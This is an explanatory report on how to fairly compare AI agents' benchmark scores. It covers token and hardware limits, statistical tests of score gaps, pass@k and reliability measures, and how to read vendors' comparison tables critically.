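Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, since the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. On its hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the token limit rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a tight limit can make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

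The runs that use the most tokens are not necessarily the most likely to pass. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, ranked the runs on each task by tokens used. The lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. An agent that gets stuck keeps using tokens, so its failed runs are often its longest. Measuring the effect of a larger budget therefore requires changing the limit.

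### Testing whether the limit was too low

Some runs that hit the time limit would have failed anyway, so counting them is a reasonable but rough way to estimate the limit's effect. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same longer time limit as Claude Code, no runs timed out, but the number of passes changed by only one.

In other cases the limit matters a great deal. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a model that passed 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. On two of the tasks, the researchers doubled the limit but left the old figure in the instructions, and passes rose from 1 in 8 to 4 in 4. The sample is tiny, but since the agents still read the old figure, it suggests that the higher enforced limit caused the improvement.

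*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) stopped agents at 5 million tokens, then repeated the experiment without the limit. Some agents did substantially better. Others had problems that more tokens would not fix. One agent mistook a workload of millions of items for one of 49, answered those 49, and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

McFadyen and colleagues use a check that needs no new runs, only a record of when each success occurred. If y(x) is the percentage of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used x tokens, the growth rate at the limit is

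g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log10(2)

Here, g is the number of percentage points a model's score gains per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1, meaning that the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. This threshold is very strict, because with five runs on each of 86 Terminal-Bench tasks, 0.3 points is about one extra pass. All six models exceeded it on Terminal-Bench, which they take as a sign that even a limit of 10 million tokens was too low to show where scores level off.

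The formula is more useful for comparing two models. Suppose A leads B by three points at the budget limit, and g is 1 for A and 6 for B. B gains five points on A with each tenfold increase in budget, so if those rates held, it would catch up at 10^(3/5) times the limit, or about four times. The tester should run both models at that budget before naming a winner.

Such runs are expensive, but large differences may show up much sooner. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The shortcut is less promising for comparing two competing models released in the same month, partly because it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will be the first to solve.

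### Plotting score against cost

When models differ in both score and cost, a plot with cost on one axis and score on the other is easier to judge than a ranking. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other beats on both. These are points on or near the frontier in *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems:

| Configuration | Score | Cost per task | Extra cost per extra point |
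|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.2% | $2.55 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43.2% | $8.21 | $0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 48.3% | $9.15 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenHands | 49.9% | $14.82 | $3.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 50.6% | $17.18 | $3.37 |

Gaining the last 2.3 points nearly doubles the cost. Spending even more didn't raise the score. The eight most expensive configurations cost $27 to $54 per task, and none scored above 49.3%.

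Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter frontier, which allows for a user splitting tasks between two agents at random. Sending 14% of the tasks to Gemini 3.8 Flash and the rest to GPT-6 Astra would cost $8.21 on average, the same as Gemini 4 Argon, and score about 45.4%, so Argon drops off the frontier. On their own leaderboard, the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they measured tokens, but in one when they measured dollars.

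A single point per model is still not enough, because the chosen effort level may favor one of them. Someone who tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra only at low effort would report a clear win for the model that loses at high effort. Running each model at three or more effort levels and joining the points gives a curve for each. Testers then don't need to decide whether one vendor's "medium" equals another's, because the plot shows what each setting cost. If the curves cross, they can report the spending level at which the better choice changes.

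### How much the computer matters

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) examines how much an agent's score depends on the computer where it installs and runs software. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its own cluster. It traced the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory limits.

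Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's system reserved that amount and shut a container down the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard's system allowed such spikes. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score rose by six points, or about five of the 89 tasks.

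Between the recommended resources and three times that amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so more than half of that gain must have come from runs that had not crashed before. With more memory, the agent could install large packages and run heavy tests.

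One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a full set of data-science software, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The size of the machine therefore affects which models pass. Anthropic found the same trend in its other models but didn't rigorously test rivals. The experiment therefore shows how much one model's score can change, but not how much the gap between two vendors' models would change.

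The effect also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting the reserved resources and the shutdown limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes in usage but close enough that the score stays the same at both. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended resources met that requirement. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

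### Providers and sampling settings

Several companies may host the same open model, and they don't all serve it equally well. Epoch AI ran popular open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found differences for every model. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. The problems were worse for newer models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

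These faults could do more damage in an agent test, because a long run gives them many more chances to occur. Kapoor and colleagues add that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, and that OpenRouter may by default serve versions compressed to different degrees. *ShellBench* excludes one combination of model and scaffold because there was no way to control which provider served the model.

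Sampling settings appear to matter less. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and Epoch AI found that popular programs for running the same benchmark set it to 0, 0.5 or 1 by default. When Epoch AI varied the temperature and the prompt for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain given how few questions there were. The test involved single answers, so it is weak evidence about agents that take many steps.

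### What to fix and record before the first run

- The exact model identifier, provider and interface. Choose the provider explicitly if the service can switch between several.
- The effort level, sent explicitly. A short trial at two levels should show different token counts. If it doesn't, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.
- The temperature and other sampling settings, or a note that the vendor's defaults applied.
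- The maximum length of one reply. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for xhigh or max effort, because the model needs room to think and act.
- The limits on tokens, money, time, steps and attempts, including whether input and cached tokens count, whether the agent can see what it has left, and what it learns after a failed attempt.
- The price list and its date, with separate prices for new input, cached input and output.
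- The processor, the reserved memory, the shutdown limit and the number of tasks running at once.
- The errors that earn a rerun. The rule must be the same for both models, or the one with the less reliable provider will lose runs that had nothing to do with its ability.
- The schedule. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect, so it is safer to alternate the two models than to run one on Monday and the other on Saturday.

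## Deciding whether a difference between models is real

Two equally good models can score differently even with the same scaffold, budget and machine, because luck affects every score. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Opus 5 passed 36 of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 31. Anyone choosing between them needs to know how easily a five-task lead could arise by chance.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

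One source of noise is the choice of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks, since users care about their future work rather than those 63 tasks. Another sample might have suited GPT-6 Astra better. The choice of tasks matters even when models always repeat their answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two such models, one right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. The second isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

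Agents also vary from run to run on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the models. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one run and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and completed the task. Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

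The grader also introduces errors. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured the share of each agent's passes on SWE-bench Verified that fail Yu and colleagues' stricter tests. This share differs between agents by more than chance explains, with a spread of about two points, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. More runs reduce only the run-to-run variation, and more tasks reduce both that and the variation from the choice of tasks. Neither reduces the error from a grader that is more lenient with one model.

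### The standard error of a gap

The standard error is the typical amount by which a result would change if someone repeated the test with new tasks and new runs. If models A and B attempt n tasks once each and pass shares p_A and p_B of them, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n]

The standard error of the difference between 36/63 and 31/63 is √(0.495/63), or about 8.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so the interval for Claude's 7.9-point lead runs from about −9 to +25 points. Claude could be much better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, or somewhat worse.

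In the PI scaffold, Claude trailed by 30.2 points with a standard error of 8.5, so the interval runs from about −47 to −14. The interaction effect, which is the difference between the gaps in the two scaffolds, is 38 points. Its standard error combines those of the two gaps and is √(8.9² + 8.5²), or about 12 points. The effect is more than three standard errors from zero, and its interval runs from 14 to 62. This is good evidence that the gap between the models depends on the scaffold, even though Claude's lead in OpenHands is not well supported.

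An interaction this large would be unlikely if the scaffold made no difference to the gap, even allowing for the fact that OpenHands and PI are the most extreme of six possible pairs of scaffolds. In that case, a pair chosen in advance would show an interaction this large about once in 500 experiments, and the most extreme of six pairs would do so at most about once in 90.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent of one another, and they ignore the fact that both models attempted the same ones.

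### Comparing the models task by task

Two models usually do well or badly on many of the same tasks. Comparing their scores task by task removes this shared variation, which makes the estimate of the gap between them more precise without requiring more runs.

Li and colleagues' results for Kimi K3 show how much this can help. Li and colleagues report that the model did better in openJiuwen than in DeepSeek Harness on 8 of the 63 tasks, worse on one and the same on 54. The lead is seven tasks, or 11.1 points. The formula above gives a standard error of 7.4 points, so the lead is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. With w wins and l losses, the paired version is

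√[w + l − (w − l)²/n] / n

which gives 4.6 points and puts the lead 2.4 standard errors from zero. This example compares two scaffolds, but the arithmetic is the same for two models.

With so few wins and losses, an exact test is safer than a standard error. The exact McNemar test drops the ties and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly. If one model wins eight tasks and the other wins one, that probability is 3.9%.

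Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, point out that this test cannot detect gaps below a minimum size. Five wins and no losses would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so it takes at least six wins to get below the usual 5% threshold. The smallest gap that a single run of n tasks can establish is therefore 6/n, or 9.5 percentage points for 63 tasks. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is too small to be significant, whichever tasks the two models solved, and so is Gemini 4 Carbon's three-task lead on the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam v1.1. Some published leads are easily large enough, such as Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead on the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, which is nearly five standard errors from zero even without pairing.

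### Bootstrapping and related tasks

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. A program draws 63 tasks at random from the 63, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all. It calculates the gap between the models on those tasks, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. Whenever the program draws a task, it must include all of that task's runs for both models.

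Starace bootstrapped the GAIA questions with 5,000 draws. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, but it is useful when there is no simple formula, as with Starace's gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. GPT-5.5's interval on the harder questions lies just above zero, but because the gap can never be negative, this would probably happen even if the scaffold had no effect.

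Both methods give intervals that are too narrow if the tasks come in related groups, such as several bugs in the same program. A model that works well on the program may fix all of them, so five such tasks provide less information than five unrelated ones. Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks in groups of five, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The 60 tasks then provide only as much information as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the calculated one.

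Miller found that accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error of a model's score on a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. For grouped tasks, testers can use a clustered standard error, which includes the correlations within each group, or bootstrap whole groups instead of single tasks.

### How many tasks a five-point difference needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size δ at the usual 5% threshold, a tester needs

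n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

tasks, where V is the variance of the difference between the models on a single task. If both models score around 50% and the tester ignores pairing, V is 0.5, and a five-point gap needs about 1,570 tasks. Pairing reduces V. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's result. At 50%, that is 0.25, which brings the number down to about 785.

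Two estimates from agent benchmarks agree with this. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated tests on 48 SWE-bench tasks and found that a true gap had to be 20.7 points to be detected 80% of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed, so a five-point gap would need about 820. Their figures for six other benchmarks imply between about 390 and 1,800 tasks. Dong and colleagues calculate that the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can detect a gap of about 6.3 points, which implies roughly 800 tasks for five points. A tester should therefore plan for about 800 tasks to detect a five-point gap, many more than most of the newer agent benchmarks have. With the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and one run each, the detectable gap is around 17 points.

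Running the same tasks again is easier than finding new ones, but it helps less. With K runs of each task, the variance becomes

V = ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K

Here σ² is a model's average run-to-run variance, and ω² measures how much the models' true chances of success differ from task to task. More runs per task shrink only the σ² term.

Suppose two models each always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third and solve the rest half the time. Suppose also that their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. Running 63 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 5.8 points for the difference between the models' scores. Running 252 different tasks once takes the same number of runs and gives 3.6 points. Even unlimited reruns of the 63 tasks would leave a standard error of 5.1 points. Treating 63 tasks with four runs each as 252 independent results would make the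 confidence interval too narrow.

Wang is more optimistic about reruns because run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the uncertainty in Wang's paired comparisons. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run noise. Reruns are very useful for comparing models this similar, but they probably help less with rival models that have different strengths, or on tasks like METR's, where all of a model's runs on a task usually had the same result.

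Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical noise levels, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for run-to-run variation. That many runs are enough to show which agent is better on the 500 tasks in the benchmark, but not on similar tasks outside it.

Rankings can also be fairly stable across reruns. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, eight agents attempted every task three times. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, although Hy4-Preview's winning score varied from 32.7% to 40.2%. All three rounds used the same tasks, so this doesn't show that the order would hold on new ones.

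### Leaderboards with many models

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% threshold would still produce about two false winners on average. Testers can use a stricter threshold, or fit all the models' results together, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes.

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, or between any two on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They suggest replacing ranks with tiers of agents that the benchmark can't separate. Rescoring SWE-bench Verified with the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not already tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours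 was already mostly noise. The stricter tests still improved the comparison by shrinking the top tier from 23 agents to five.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested 5,371 pairs of runs from seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The share of pairs they could not distinguish ranged from 21.9% on USACO (307 tasks) to 100% on SciCode (65 tasks) and AssistantBench (33 tasks). On the 48 SWE-bench tasks, the top run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a run that cost $34.16, but the test could not distinguish the two.

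Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two agents are equal. On those 48 tasks, only 4.8% of pairs had a 90% interval for the difference that lay entirely within ten points of zero. To claim that a cheaper agent is as good, a tester should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the interval rules out any larger loss.

### One success, any success or every success

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently when they repeat a task. Testers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs on the same task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, as well as pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. If an agent has a chance p of solving a particular task, pass@1 is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The benchmark score for each measure is its average over all tasks.

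An agent that always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. Its pass^4 is (1 + 0 + 1/16)/3, or about 35%. An agent with an independent 50% chance on every run of every task has the same pass@1, but its pass^4 is only about 6%. So the average score alone doesn't determine pass^k.

In one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the model had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. Testers who have m runs of a task with c successes should estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(m, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The simpler formula (c/m)^k overestimates pass^k on average.

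The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A has a 55% chance of solving every task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. A leads on pass@1 by 55% to 50%, but B leads on pass^4 by 50% to 9%. pass@k is useful when tests or a person can pick out a successful attempt, but pass^k is more useful when the agent has to work unattended.

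Published tables don't always use the same measure. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), reporting pass@4 instead of pass@1 raises scores on τ²-bench by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Reporting an agent's best run is also misleading. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, an Opus and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model could not reproduce its score reliably.

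### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide it into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, tool faults and changes to its environment.
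- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench customer-service tasks five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

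The dimensions improved unevenly. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled tool faults well, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which questions they would get wrong. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

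Part of the lag in consistency may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure it. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the model always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. A model that used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time has become more useful, yet its consistency score has fallen from 1 to 0. pass^k avoids this problem because it never falls when a model's chance of success rises.

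The trend across 15 models is better evidence than a comparison of any two of them, because 26 τ-bench tasks are too few to distinguish models that perform similarly. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark and doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure, because capability guarantees reliability only when accuracy is near perfect. If a model always fails the same 10% of tasks, its users can learn to give those tasks to someone else, but they can't if the failures change from run to run. This consistency matters more for an agent that issues refunds on its own than for a coding assistant whose user reviews every change.

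## Reading a vendor's comparison table

Few buyers can run the 800 or so tasks needed to detect a five-point gap, so most rely on the table that a vendor publishes with its new model. The results in the table usually come from different testers, scaffolds and settings, although putting the new model and its rivals in adjacent columns makes them look like a single experiment. The details are in footnotes or in the system card, a long document about the model's tests and risks.

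### Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one or the other leads on 13 of the 15 lines in the comparison table. That tally overstates Fable's performance, because it includes tests of hacking and protein design that Mythos won. Several lines also have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model.

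| Test | Scores | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Carbon 41.1% | Fable at xhigh effort, Carbon at medium |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Carbon 61.2% | 34 tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2 41.3%, GPT-6 Astra about 21% | 240 projects |
| Business automation | Carbon 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% | One of two lines that neither new model leads |
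| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head | Opus 5.5 1,800, Fable 5.2 1,785 | Both models are Anthropic's |
| CyScenarioBench | Mythos 5.2 ahead of GPT-6 Cyber | The companies used different tasks |

The FrontierCode line may be fair to Google even though Fable had the higher effort setting. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, ran each model five times at every effort level on the first version and published the result for the best level. If Carbon's figure follows the same rule, medium was its best setting. That would fit *ShellBench*, which found that Carbon did worse at higher effort. Carbon was still in limited release when Anthropic published the table, so its score more likely came from Google or Cognition than from a run by Anthropic.

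On that line, Fable scores 6.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about eight of the 132 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error of that difference would be 6.1 points. Comparing the models task by task would reduce it to about 4.4, and repeated runs would lower it further, but the two percentages alone don't establish a lead. The scores also reflect the scaffold each model ran in, and Epoch AI notes that the scaffolds on version 1.1 varied and included Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

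The top score also doesn't show the cost. Franzen reports that Fable averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task at high effort. Opus 5.5 needed max effort to reach nearly the same score, at $12.82 per task, even though its tokens cost half as much as Fable's. At max effort, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at xhigh.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that gives agents 20 hours for each task. The benchmark has only 34 tasks, so Fable's 4.4-point lead amounts to about one and a half tasks. The AA-Briefcase result is just as close. If its ranking uses the same scale as chess ratings, Opus 5.5's 15-point lead means it would win about 52% of its comparisons with Fable.

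The lead of about 20 points on the Remote Labor Index is too large to be luck, but changing the scaffold alone has moved some models' scores by more than that on other benchmarks. The result is good evidence that one agent did better than the other, and weaker evidence that its underlying model is more capable.

The rival models in such a table can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, and in *ShellBench* it beat Fable 5.2 by three points when both ran at their highest effort.

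### OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's table from September 2026 has 40 rows, 13 of which contain only OpenAI's own models. Of the other 27, GPT-6 Astra leads outright in 21, ties in one and trails a Claude model in five. Ten of the 27 have no score for Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, and show an older Claude instead. This may only reflect timing, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI also left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because those models refused most of the questions.

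OpenAI explains many of the differences in conditions in its footnotes:

| Row | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score | Difference in conditions | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | Extra instructions for GPT-6 Astra | GPT |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% (Opus 5) | OpenAI's own scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, with two settings changed | Probably GPT |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) | Three changes to the test behind Claude's scores | Unclear |
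| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% (Fable 5.1) | No time limit for GPT; "Fable" scores really from Mythos | One favours each |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | Benchmark's authors ran Claude under official settings | No clear favourite |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% (Fable 5) | OpenAI ran Claude itself, with GPT-5.4 as grader | Possibly GPT |

The extra FrontierCode instructions told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what FrontierCode's graders look for. OpenAI says that Codex uses a similar message and that it did not optimise this one for the benchmark. But nobody knows what Claude would have scored with the same instructions, and GPT-6 Astra still finished 0.2 points behind Fable 5.

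OpenAI refers readers to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026) for the three changes to BenchCAD. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra also took the modified test, so the 11.6-point lead is hard to interpret. On OSWorld, however, OpenAI used Claude's score under the official settings instead of one that Anthropic obtained with modified tasks and grading.

OpenAI's release page names no scaffold for most of the coding rows, gives the number of attempts only for SRE-Bench (a test of reverse engineering), and includes no margins of error. It does disclose that each score is the model's highest at any effort level. The highest of several scores is partly luck, and customers rarely know in advance which setting will work best.

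Anthropic published its own table for Fable 5.1 that month, and a blog post by the AI company Vellum reproduces its scores on Terminal-Bench-Science. They overlap with OpenAI's:

| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Two of the scores match exactly, which suggests that one company copied the other's figures or that both used the same source. The other two differ, so each company's table shows its own model ahead between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so this could happen without either company doing anything wrong.

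### Misleading tables made of true numbers

A vendor can mislead readers by choosing which benchmarks to print. Suppose a vendor tests its own model and an equally good competitor on 30 benchmarks. Its model will lead on about 15 by luck, and a table of only those 15 will show it winning every comparison.

Readers can't tell from a finished table whether the vendor chose the rows after seeing the results. They can compare it with the vendor's previous table to see which tests have disappeared, and look for other results from the same benchmark makers. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* also reports that Fable 5 came second on APEX-Agents, another Mercor test. A table with only the first result would give a very different impression. To OpenAI's credit, its table includes tests its model clearly loses, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-6 Astra is 7.8 points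 behind Fable 5.1.

A vendor can create a lead in the same way by running its own model in a better scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, the benchmark's standard scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to a leaderboard by the company Morph cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so Claude led the other five by at most 4.9 points. A table that put Claude's 55.4% beside its rivals' SEAL scores would show it leading all of them by at least 9.5 points.

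The scaffold may not account for all 9.5 points, because the two runs may also have differed in effort or limits. A buyer reading that imaginary table would still overestimate Claude's advantage, even though all its numbers were accurate.

### Why vendors use their own scaffolds

Vendors have good reasons to publish results from their native scaffolds. A customer who uses Opus 4.5 in Claude Code gets the agent that scored 55.4%. The vendor also knows how tools should behave to suit its model, while a tester with a generic scaffold can easily underestimate the model. Li and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since native scaffolds usually beat the average of the shared ones.

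This is a good defence of the score in a vendor's own column. It is much weaker for the other columns, because the vendor knows less about a rival's model and has little incentive to get the best out of it. The defence also works only if the vendor tested the product it sells. OpenAI warns that its scores come from its research environment or its API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly.

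A product comparison can show clearly what was tested. The leaderboard for the programming language Kotlin lists "Claude Code + Opus 5.5 high" at 75.3 and "Codex + GPT 6 Astra high" at 70.7, along with the average minutes and steps per task. The labels show that both the scaffold and the model differ.

### The proposal to require disclosure

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that agent scores on long tasks should count as evidence about models only if testers disclose the scaffold and either run all models in the same one or vary it systematically and report the effect. They also proposed that each result come with a card describing the limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, checks and permissions.

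Their argument is that among similar models on long tasks, the scaffold often affects scores more than the model does. To test this, they ran three models in three scaffolds, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks, while the full one could detect repeated actions and return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models (18.5 against 2.4 squared percentage points).

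That ratio depends heavily on the study's design, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar scores and scaffolds with very different features. Luck may also explain most of the variance between the models. If rerunning these agents changed 13% of results, as Liu and Han found on hard tasks, three identical models would show an average variance of about 2.2. The scaffold effect is far larger, so it is probably real, but dividing it by a number that may be mostly noise doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

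The evidence that scaffolds changed the ranking is weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, the most that three models in three scaffolds can produce. But if chance alone decided the order in each scaffold, six reversals would still occur about 47% of the time. They also cite a search tool that raised models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. With gains that similar, the tool could have reversed their order only if the two models started within about 0.1 points of each other, or if only one of them had it.

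The proposal is still sensible, and Li and colleagues' results, in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed places, support it better than this experiment does. But meeting its conditions doesn't make a lead reliable. Mercor ran every model on APEX-Agents in the same ReAct scaffold and published effort levels and margins of error. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6%, plus or minus 3.9, and Fable 5 scored 45.0%, plus or minus 4.1. The gap of 4.6 points is smaller than its own margin of error, which is about 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure may not stop testers from picking a scaffold that favors their model.

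The rule is also too strict for very large leads. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench held in every scaffold that Li and colleagues tried with both models. Disclosure matters most when the scaffold could account for the whole lead.

### What an independent rerun can correct

An outside tester can give both models the same tasks, limits and scaffold, which removes mismatched settings and copied figures. The results can differ a lot from the vendor's. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's table puts its own model, GPT-6 Astra, 12 points ahead of Fable 5.1 (64.6% to 52.6%), a smaller lead than the 28 points in Snorkel AI's figures.

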